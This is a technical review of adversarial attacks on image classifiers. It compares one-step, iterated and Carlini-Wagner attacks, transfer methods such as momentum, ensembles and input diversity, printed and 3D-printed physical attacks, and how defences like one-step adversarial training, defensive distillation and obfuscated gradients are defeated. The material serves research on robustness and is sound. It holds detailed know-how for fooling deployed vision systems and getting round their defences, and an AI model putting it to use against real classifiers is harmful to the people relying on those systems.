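| ImageNet, any wrong label | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| ImageNet, random label | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| ImageNet, least likely label | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 (100%) |

The biggest differences are in the targeted tests on ImageNet. When the target labels were chosen at random, the one-step attack needed changes of about 16 brightness levels on average, the iterated attack about 2.5 and Carlini and Wagner's attack about 1.5. These averages cover only successful attacks, so the one-step figure comes from about 20 of the 1,000 images. Those images were presumably among the easier ones to attack, so the comparison probably makes the one-step attack look stronger than it is.

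A targeted attack depends more on direction than an untargeted one does. To get any wrong label, the attacker only has to move the image out of the correct class's region, and many directions lead out of it. To get one particular label out of 999, the attacker has to move the image into that label's region. A straight step in a slightly wrong direction can miss this region at every budget, as the one-step attack in the two-pixel example never reaches a loss of 1.

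Going from one step to many strengthens an attack more than going from the iterated attack to full optimisation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the iterated attack always succeeded, and for random and hardest labels its perturbations were only 8–21% larger than Carlini and Wagner's. Full optimisation had a larger advantage on ImageNet, where the iterated attack needed about 1.7 times the distortion for random labels and 3 times for the least likely label.

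Two results in the table show no advantage for Carlini and Wagner's attack. In the untargeted ImageNet test, all three attacks succeeded every time with a mean distortion of 0.004. An 8-bit image cannot change by less than one brightness level, or about 0.0039, so the attacks may have reached the smallest change that can be stored. The tie shows that an undefended Inception v3 network is very easy to fool, but not which attack is best. The search over ε also favours the one-step attack, because it lets the attacker stop before overshooting.

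The other exception is the easiest label on CIFAR-10, where the iterated attack needed an average distortion of 0.0078 (almost exactly two of its 1/256 steps) and Carlini and Wagner's needed 0.0092. This contradicts their claim that their attacks found closer adversarial examples on every dataset and for every norm. Their max-norm attack lowers its threshold by 10% at a time, so it can finish slightly above the true minimum, which might explain part of the gap.

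Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and max-norm attacks were about 10 times slower than the iterated attack, and typically 10 to 100 times slower than other earlier methods. They did not publish exact times because they had optimised some of the programs more than others. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, so the extra time matters little to someone who wants to fool a classifier with one picture, but much more in adversarial training, which needs new examples at every training step.

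### Results with equal computation

Carlini and Wagner's comparison does not show how the attacks would rank with equal computation. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, comes closer because it limited every attack to 2,000 passes per image. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result that any attack found.

For the max norm on CIFAR-10, the one-step attack scored 62.9%, the best implementation of the iterated attack 94.6%, and the targeted version of Auto-PGD 97.6%. These are averages over five networks, four of which have defences. Going from one step to many added almost 32 percentage points, and Auto-PGD's automatic step size and choice of targets added another 3. On ImageNet, the iterated attack scored 98% and the best attack 99.2%.

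The one-step attack cannot use all the computation it is allowed. Its search over ε took about 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, while the iterated attack took almost 2,000 passes. The one-step attack got about two-thirds of the iterated attack's score with about 3% of the passes. An attacker with more computation available would have to use it on a different method, since a finer search over ε does not change the attack's direction.

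Carlini and Wagner's attack ranks differently depending on the norm. Its weakest implementation for the max norm scored 62.5%, slightly below the one-step attack. The L2 version scored up to 96% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, close to the iterated attack's 97.4%.

The L2 one-step attack scored only about 45% on that network. It follows the gradient itself rather than its signs, so its low score comes from using only one gradient and not from information lost by taking signs.

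More steps do not help if the implementation uses them badly. One library's version of the L2 iterated attack scored 34.2% on the same network, lower than the one-step attack, despite using about 1,600 passes per image. For this reason, Cinà and colleagues compared implementations separately instead of giving each attack a single score.

Recent measurements on transformers support the idea that extra steps matter more at larger budgets. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared one-step and seven-step PGD perturbations while fine-tuning two pretrained image models, Swin and ViT, on adversarial examples. It measured the cosine similarity of the two perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the ratio of the losses they caused. At small budgets, the perturbations were similar enough that the one-step attack could replace PGD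 and save time. At larger budgets, the one-step attack was less effective, and at ε = 32 a model trained on its examples was only about half as robust as one trained with PGD.

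## When is the one-step attack as good or better?

The one-step attack is the weakest of the three when the attacker has the model's parameters and can feed images straight into it. It can still be the better choice when computation is scarce, when the attacker has to fool a different model, or when the image reaches the classifier through a camera. In the last two cases, later attacks work better.

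### Cost

Computing gradients takes most of the time in all three attacks, so the number of gradients is a good guide to how long each attack takes. The table assumes a computer that calculates 1,000 gradients per second.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Time for one image | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1 | 0.001 s | 50 s |
| Iterated, ε = 16 | 20 | 0.02 s | 17 minutes |
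| Carlini and Wagner, comparison of objectives | 200,000 | 200 s | 116 days |

The last row covers Carlini and Wagner's long search over c, which used more steps than their attack needs. Even this search would take only a few minutes per picture.

Speed matters when the attacker needs many examples, as in adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network for about 150,000 steps on 50 machines. After the first 10,000 steps, each machine replaced 16 of the 32 images in every batch with new adversarial examples, about 112 million in all. The one-step attack needs one gradient per example. They drew each example's budget at random, with an average of about 5.8, so the iterated attack with their usual settings would have needed about seven gradients per example, or roughly 800 million gradients in total.

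This saving is worthwhile only if the one-step examples are good enough. In the fine-tuning experiments with Swin and ViT, they were good enough only at small budgets.

### Transfer from one network to another

Kurakin and colleagues tested how well adversarial examples transfer between their four undefended ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16. They measured both the transfer rate, which is the share of examples fooling the source network that also fooled the target, and the error rate, which is the share of all 1,000 altered images that fooled the target.

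| Source and target | Measure | One-step | Iterated | Iterated, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 to its second copy | Transfer rate | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Inception v3 to its second copy | Error rate | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Inception v3 to Inception v4 | Transfer rate | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| Inception v3 to Inception v4 | Error rate | 45% | 42% | 27% |

Between the two copies of Inception v3, the one-step attack leads by 10 percentage points on the transfer rate but only 1 point on the error rate. The lead is smaller on the error rate because the iterated attack fools the source network more often, so it has more successful examples that can transfer.

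Error rates on the second copy of the network can be roughly estimated from those on the source, which were 65% for the one-step attack, 78% for the iterated attack and 100% for the least-likely-class attack. The source gets about 22% of images wrong without any attack, so the attacks caused errors on about 43%, 56% and 78% of images. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives 24%, 26% and 10% of all images. The second copy would presumably also get about 22% wrong without an attack, which brings the estimates to 46%, 48% and 32%. The measured rates were 52%, 51% and 32%. Some of the difference probably comes from images that failed on the source but fooled the second copy, which the transfer rate doesn't count. The one-step attack fails most often on the source, so these images could add the most to its rate.

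The transfer rate is the better guide for an attacker who can choose which pictures to use, because examples that fail on the substitute are easy to discard, while the error rate is better for one who has to alter every picture. The one-step attack had the higher error rate for all 12 pairs of different networks, by 1 to 10 points. Its lead was larger for top-5 error, which was 28% against 17% between the two copies of Inception v3.

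Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks are best for black-box use, and that models get some indirect protection because iterated examples transfer poorly. Both conclusions were reasonable for the attacks they tested, but research the next year overturned them.

### Why do extra steps reduce transfer?

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterated attacks overfit by exploiting details of one network's parameters that other networks do not share. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) provided some evidence for this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They varied the number of steps from 1 to 10 on Inception v3, and the iterated attack's success on other networks gradually fell as the number rose.

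Their explanation is that networks learn similar decision boundaries, but each also has small exceptional regions of its own. An attack that follows one network's gradient closely can end up in such a region, where the loss is high for that network only. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, similarly argues that if an example lies on a narrow peak of the substitute's loss, even a slight mismatch between the two models can make the loss on the target much lower.

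The size of the perturbation may also matter. The one-step attack changes almost every pixel by the full budget ε, while the iterated attack changes some pixels by much less. At the same ε, the one-step perturbation therefore usually has a larger L2 norm, which gives the one-step attack a slight advantage.

### Transfer of the smallest perturbations

Minimum-distortion attacks have another disadvantage because they stop just past the source network's boundary. If the target's boundary is slightly further away, the example does not reach it.

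Szegedy and colleagues showed this with three small MNIST networks. They trained networks A and B on one half of the training images and network C on the other half, then found the smallest perturbations that made A misclassify images. They then lengthened each perturbation without changing its direction.

| Images | Size per pixel | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbations for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
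| The same, lengthened | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The lengthened perturbations fooled B almost every time, although B has a different number of units from A. So the direction of the original perturbations had transferred well, but they were too short. Network C, which was trained on none of A's training images, was harder to fool, but its error rate still rose from 5.9% to 43%.

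Carlini and Wagner's attack can push examples further past the decision boundary if the attacker raises its confidence parameter κ, but a moderate increase was not enough to make them transfer well on ImageNet. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran the attack with κ = 10 on four normally trained networks. The examples fooled the network they were made on at least 99.9% of the time, but fooled the other three only 5–16% of the time. The attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so this result is not directly comparable with those for the one-step and iterated attacks, whose perturbations may have been larger.

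### Momentum

If iterated attacks transfer badly because they follow one network too closely, the remedy is to make each step depend less on that network's gradient at a single point. Dong and colleagues did this with momentum, which lets earlier gradients influence the current step:

gₙ₊₁ = μgₙ + ∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)/‖∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α sign(gₙ₊₁).

Here g starts at zero, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every step's gradient the same overall size. The decay factor μ controls how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. The best value was about 1, and a value of 1 adds up all the scaled gradients so far. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the total change to the image cannot exceed the budget.

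Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient entries over five steps are 5, 3, −2, 1 and −4, in millionths. The ordinary iterated attack moves the pixel up, up, down, up and down, a net movement of one step up. With momentum (μ = 1), the pixel follows the sign of the running total instead. The totals are 5, 8, 6, 7 and 3, so the pixel moves up all five times. Brief reversals in the gradient, which are more likely to reflect peculiarities of the source network, don't change its direction.

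Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception v3 with ε = 16 and tested them on Inception v4. The one-step attack succeeded on 28.2% of images, the ordinary iterated attack on 22.8% and the momentum attack on 48.8%. On Inception v3, the momentum attack matched the iterated attack's 100% success, so the attacker no longer had to choose between success on the source model and success on another model.

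### Ensembles

Attacking several networks at once also prevents overfitting, because an example that has to fool all of them cannot depend on the peculiarities of one. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' logits and computed the loss from the result, which worked better than averaging the probabilities or losses.

Each attack targeted three networks together, and its examples were then tested on Inception v3, which was not among the three. The one-step attack succeeded on 45.7% of images, the iterated attack on 72.1% and the momentum attack on 87.9%. Attacking an ensemble was therefore enough, even without momentum, to put the iterated attack well ahead of the one-step attack. The one-step attack benefited less because it fit the ensemble poorly, fooling even the combined model only 55.7% of the time.

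Dong and colleagues compare this to training a model. The adversarial example corresponds to the model, the source networks to its training data, and transfer to performance on new data. Using more source networks usually helps an adversarial example transfer, just as more training data usually helps a model generalise. A momentum attack on an ensemble won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017.

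### Input diversity

Xie and colleagues varied the image instead of the network. At each step, their attack has a 50% chance of transforming the current image before computing the gradient. The transformation enlarges the 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 329 × 329, then pads it with zeros to 330 × 330, with a random amount of padding on each side. The gradient passes back through these operations to the original pixels. Such steps do little to strengthen a perturbation that works only when every pixel is in the right place.

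The table gives their success rates for examples made on Inception v3, with ε = 15. The last column is for a version of Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples from several networks.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Iterated | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Iterated with input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
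| Iterated with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| Iterated with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

Input diversity alone did not beat the one-step attack on ResNet-152 or the adversarially trained network. With momentum added, it succeeded about twice as often as the one-step attack on each of the three unseen networks. Using an ensemble of six source networks helped further, and the combined attack then fooled the adversarially trained network on 44.6% of images, compared with 12.9% for the ordinary iterated attack.

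Input diversity can help or hurt, depending on the source network. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, added it to the momentum attack and tested the resulting examples on four unseen ImageNet networks. It raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source was adversarially trained.

Jiang and Chen suggest that random resizing averages out noise in the gradient but also pushes the gradient away from the direction that suits the unaltered image. An adversarially trained network has little noise to remove, so only the drawback remains. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and on CIFAR-100 the effect was close to zero. In their experiments, switching to the adversarially trained source without input diversity raised the success rate by 32 points, more than twice the gain from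 input diversity on the ordinary source.

### Transfer attacks in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings. Most used ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16, and most untargeted attacks took 10 steps. The targets were seven other undefended networks and five defences. The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, which favours the iterated attack, so the averages below leave it out.

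| Attack | VGG-16 | Swin transformer | Adversarially trained network | Average of 12 unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 54.6% | 19.4% | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| Iterated | 36.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| Momentum with input diversity | 71.0% | 45.3% | 41.4% | 45.6% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 90.4% |

The one-step attack still beats the ordinary iterated attack on all 12 unseen targets, so the finding of Kurakin and colleagues holds for the attacks they compared. It also beats momentum, by 15.8% to 13.3%, on one target, DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean images. But it is far behind the best recent attack, OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. The figures for the adversarially trained network hardly differ among the first four attacks, probably because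 the images counted are mostly ones that the network gets wrong even without an attack.

Targeted examples are harder to transfer. In the same benchmark, the best targeted attack based on transforming the input used 300 steps. It fooled most of the undefended networks more than 75% of the time, but against four of the five defences it produced the chosen label on less than 3% of images.

Nearly all the leading transfer attacks build on the iterated attack. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the iterated method as their common basis, but reports that a considerable gap remains between white-box and black-box success. OPS has almost closed this gap for untargeted attacks on undefended networks at a budget of 16, but it remains wide for targeted attacks and for some defences.

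### Photographs of printed images

An attacker may be unable to feed pixels directly into a classifier that gets its images from a camera. To test whether adversarial examples still work through a camera, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images side by side on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Codes in the corners of each page let a program find the pictures, correct the perspective and crop them. They took the photos in ordinary indoor light with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, and did not carefully control the angle or distance.

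They used 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of attack and budget, and gave the photographs to Inception v3. They then calculated the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that the classifier labels correctly after the photograph:

destruction rate = (successful examples that the photograph undoes) / (all successful examples).

An example counts as successful if the classifier was right about the original image and wrong about the altered one before printing.

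| Attack at ε = 16 | Accuracy before printing | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterated | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed how the attacks ranked by effectiveness. The least-likely-class attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero before printing, but reduced it the least afterwards. Even then, accuracy was below the 71–80% measured on photographs of unaltered images.

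The samples are small, with only about 50 successful examples for the one-step attack at this budget. That is enough to establish a difference between 12.5% and 40.4%, but not a much smaller one. At ε = 4, the rates were 46.7% and 52.4%, a gap that could be due to chance. The one-step attack therefore has a clear advantage over the ordinary iterated attack only at a large budget.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to the iterated attacks' subtler perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily. A second test supports this. It used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and mislabelled with at least 80% confidence after it. This selection reduced the one-step attack's destruction rate from 12.5% to 5.1% but raised the iterated attack's from 40.4% to 60.0%. For the iterated attack, high confidence apparently indicated a perturbation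 that depended on exact pixel values.

They also applied simple changes to 1,000 images by computer. Adjusting the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of one-step and ordinary iterated examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine detail, undid up to 80–90% of examples from the iterated methods.

### Optimising for the camera

None of the attacks in this experiment took the camera into account, so Kurakin and colleagues regarded their success rates as a lower limit. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the expected changes in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an image x′ that gets a chosen label on average over many random transformations T:

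maximise the average over T of [log p(target | T(x′)) − λ·d(T(x′), T(x))].

The distance d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, using a colour scale that roughly matches human vision. The constant λ weights this difference, like the constant c in Szegedy and colleagues' attack. At each step, the attacker draws new random transformations, computes the gradient through them and changes the image in the direction that helps the attack on average. A perturbation that works from only one angle adds little to this average.

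Input diversity also transforms the image at random during the attack, but it uses at most one transformation per step and is meant to fool other networks. Expectation over transformation is meant for an attacker who has the classifier's gradients and wants the attack to keep working when the image is changed.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random target labels. They applied 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise to each adversarial image. On average, Inception v3 assigned the target label to 96.4% of the transformed versions.

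They then extended the method to solid objects by altering the surface colours. From a given viewpoint, each pixel of the rendered object is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Each step averaged over 40 rendered views. For two objects 3D-printed in colour, the transformations also covered camera noise, lighting and printing errors. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, and as a turtle in only 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10.

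This task is much harder than the one Kurakin and colleagues set, because the attack had to produce a particular label from many angles. The results cannot be compared directly at equal perturbation size, because the method penalises visible changes but sets no fixed limit on their size. Athalye and colleagues found that larger perturbations are generally needed for a wider range of transformations, and for solid objects than for flat pictures.

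## Why do defences that stop one-step attacks fail against stronger ones?

A one-step attack uses a single gradient, computed at the original image. A defence can stop it by making that gradient useless, even if adversarial examples still exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker can get round it by computing gradients at other points, changing the loss, or using another network to make the examples.

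### Adversarial training on ImageNet

In adversarial training, the network learns to give adversarial examples their correct labels. Kurakin and colleagues trained their Inception v3 network on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class. The loss for each batch of 32 images was

(sum of 16 clean losses + 0.3 × sum of 16 adversarial losses) / (16 + 0.3 × 16).

The adversarial half had about 23% of the total weight. Training used a range of budgets because a network trained with only one became robust only to that budget.

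The table gives the network's accuracy under three attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary network, ε = 16 | Defended, ε = 2 | Defended, ε = 4 | Defended, ε = 8 | Defended, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | 29.5% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 0.7% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterated | 25.9% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The defence worked well against the one-step attack, raising accuracy at a budget of 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, and it reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1 percentage point. But under the iterated least-likely-class attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Under the untargeted iterated attack, the defended network was 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one at every budget.

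Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples. This took much more computation, did not make the network robust and lowered its accuracy on clean images. They suggested that robustness to such a large class of inputs might need much larger networks.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with the standard untargeted one-step attack, it correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of attacked images at a budget of 8. They call this label leaking, because the network learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation.

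Logistic regression shows how this is possible. With labels y of +1 and −1, the one-step perturbation is −εy sign(w), so every image in a class gets the same pattern, and the two classes get opposite patterns. A network that recognised these patterns could identify the class from them alone and ignore the picture. The perturbations for a deep network vary more, but Kurakin and colleagues believe they are still simple and predictable enough to learn. The effect disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

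Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had the same problem. At ε = 0.3 it leaked 79 labels out of 10,000, so it classified those 79 examples correctly only when the attack had used the correct label. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than this.

The remedy is an attack that does not use the correct label. Using the predicted label instead is good enough for testing, but it worked badly for training. For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommend aiming at a random class or the least likely one. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained with predicted labels had 40.0% accuracy under the untargeted one-step attack at a budget of 16, compared with 36.7% for an undefended network and 72.2% for one trained with the least likely class.

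Label leaking does not explain why these defences fail against iterated attacks. The network in the table above was trained on adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class, which did not leak labels, and its accuracy against iterated attacks still fell to 1.5%.

### How can training make the gradient misleading?

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain the failure by what one-step training rewards. It minimises the average of

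J(x′, y), where x′ is the one-step adversarial example.

A network can reach the same low training loss in two ways. It can keep the loss low for every perturbation within the budget, which is what the trainer wants. Or it can distort the loss surface near each image so that the one-step attack produces a harmless perturbation, while others within the budget still cause a high loss. Tramèr and colleagues compare the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system achieves its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

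Suppose an image has one pixel, the attacker can change it by any amount a from −1 to 1, and the loss is

0.1 + 0.1a + a² − 1.1a³.

The gradient at a = 0 is 0.1, so the one-step attack raises the pixel to a = 1. The loss there is 0.1, the same as for the original image. The attack misses a = −1, where the loss is 2.1. An iterated attack with two steps of 0.5 also fails, because the gradient at 0.5 is still positive. If the attacker first moves the pixel by 0.5 in a random direction, the attack starts at −0.5 half the time. The gradient there is about −1.7, so the next step takes the pixel to −1 and the attack succeeds.

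Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of such bending in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached, compared with 7% on the defended network. The cosine similarity between one-step and iterated perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the defended one. The average gradient was longer on the defended network (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat.

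One-step examples made on the defended network were also less effective against other networks. They fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. So the defended network had learned to make the attack generate weak perturbations, not just to resist strong ones.

Adding a random step exposed the weakness. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16 for attacks aimed at the least likely class. Both networks misclassify 22% of clean images.

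| Attack | Gradients | Ordinary Inception v3 | Defended Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one-step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Iterated, two steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

A second gradient step was sometimes more effective than the random step against networks trained this way. On a defended Inception-ResNet v2, the two-step attack caused a 41.6% error rate, compared with 37.5% for the random-step attack.

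### Attacks from other networks

Kurakin and colleagues had expected their defence to work against black-box attackers, because iterated examples transferred poorly. Tramèr and colleagues showed that one-step examples were enough to defeat it, and that these worked better when made without the defended network's gradient. The defended Inception v3 misclassified 36.3% of the examples made on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 26.6% of those made directly on the defended network.

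As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples used in training from other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training cannot weaken these examples by distorting the network's own loss surface. For Inception-ResNet v2, the highest error rate among 20 transferred attacks fell from 34.5% with ordinary one-step training to 27.0%, compared with 20.2% on clean images. White-box attacks with a random step or several steps still worked about as well as before.

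The Inception-ResNet v2 network ranked first among 70 submissions in the first round of a 2017 defence competition, which scored defences by their average accuracy over all the submitted attacks. In the final round, the winning defence averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network, and its accuracy never fell below 53.6%.

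### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on one-step adversarial examples can become robust to PGD over many passes through the training data, then lose almost all of that robustness within a single pass. Its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even rises, so a trainer who checks only that figure will not notice the loss. Researchers call this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting, and it fits Tramèr and colleagues' account of a network that learns to mislead the attack.

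Adding a random first step to the attack used in training does not reliably prevent this failure. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from their random-step attack. The network reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Randomly removing input pixels during training helped in some cases on MNIST, but Tramèr and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it significantly lowers accuracy there.

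Wong, Rice and Kolter made one-step training more effective in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020). They started each attack at a random point anywhere within the budget and took a larger gradient step than Tramèr and colleagues had. They also tested the network against PGD as it trained, and stopped training when its robustness collapsed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), found that random starts were not enough at larger perturbation budgets. They added a penalty that grows as the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ more in direction. This encourages a loss that is closer to linear near each image, but each training step takes more computation.

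At small budgets, where one-step and PGD examples are often similar, Mądry and colleagues consider the one-step attack adequate for training.

### The min-max formulation

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as one minimisation problem that contains a maximisation problem:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum of J(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε],

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner problem is the attacker's fixed-budget problem, and the outer problem is training. If the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. One-step training replaces this maximum with an estimate that the network can make too low. PGD gives a better estimate.

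Each training step first runs PGD on the images, then holds the perturbations fixed and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is the gradient at the worst perturbation. Its conditions do not hold exactly here, since ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

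When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples with large perturbation budgets (ε), the networks did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. The table gives the accuracy of their PGD-trained networks, with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for MNIST and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
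| PGD, as in training (40 or 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, strongest settings | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Stronger attacks still do more damage, but they no longer make accuracy collapse. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the one-step attack and the strongest PGD attack is about 10 percentage points, compared with 72 points between the one-step and iterated least-likely-class attacks on Kurakin and colleagues' defended network. Transferred examples also do less damage than direct attacks, as expected when the gradients are useful.

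This robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images. The same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training, about 8 points more. Seven PGD steps also require seven extra gradients for each training example. Small networks could not learn the task and gave every image the same label, which fits Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that iterated training needs larger networks.

The MNIST result may be weak evidence about harder datasets. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so shifting them by 0.3 usually doesn't change how they round.

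Mądry and colleagues also warn against testing only with the one-step attack. An earlier study used it and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. When ε is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be that accurate against every attack of that size.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. It does not use adversarial examples. Instead, it trains a network in four steps:

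1. Train a first network, dividing its logits by a constant T (the temperature) before the softmax.
2. Record its output probabilities for the training images, with the same T.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities, again with the same T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

In early tests, defensive distillation reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to rounding. During training, the network's logits are divided by a temperature T. If T is 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. The absolute values of its logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At test time the logits are no longer divided by T, and they are so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero.

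Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use logits, succeeded on 100% of images for distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack had failed on these networks, but it worked once Carlini and Wagner gave it their objective or divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax. L-BFGS already took many steps, so it had not failed because it took too few.

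Dividing the logits by T also restores the gradient that the one-step attack uses, but distillation still resists this attack. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

Raising the temperature in defensive distillation made an earlier attack fail more often, but it did not make networks safer against a stronger one. In the original tests on MNIST, the earlier attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the distance to the nearest adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

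Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no security. On MNIST, it raised the average L2 distance of their attack for random targets only from 1.76 to 2.2. Their conclusion is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But even a distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than three brightness levels.

They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, and when they raised the confidence parameter κ to 40, all the examples also fooled the distilled network. A κ of about 20 was enough for examples made on one ordinary network to fool another.

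### Defences that fool PGD

PGD needs useful gradients as well, so a defence that disrupts them throughout the budget can stop it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box security without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, defines these defences as ones whose construction necessarily causes gradient masking, and describes the same three types:

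- **Shattered gradients** come from operations with no usable derivative. If a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.1, small changes usually have no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the network forwards but treat it as a smooth function when computing the gradient. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the network or the image. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation.
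- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** often come from running a network many times in a row, with each output as the next input. The attacker can rewrite the problem with different variables, so that the gradient does not have to pass through the whole chain.

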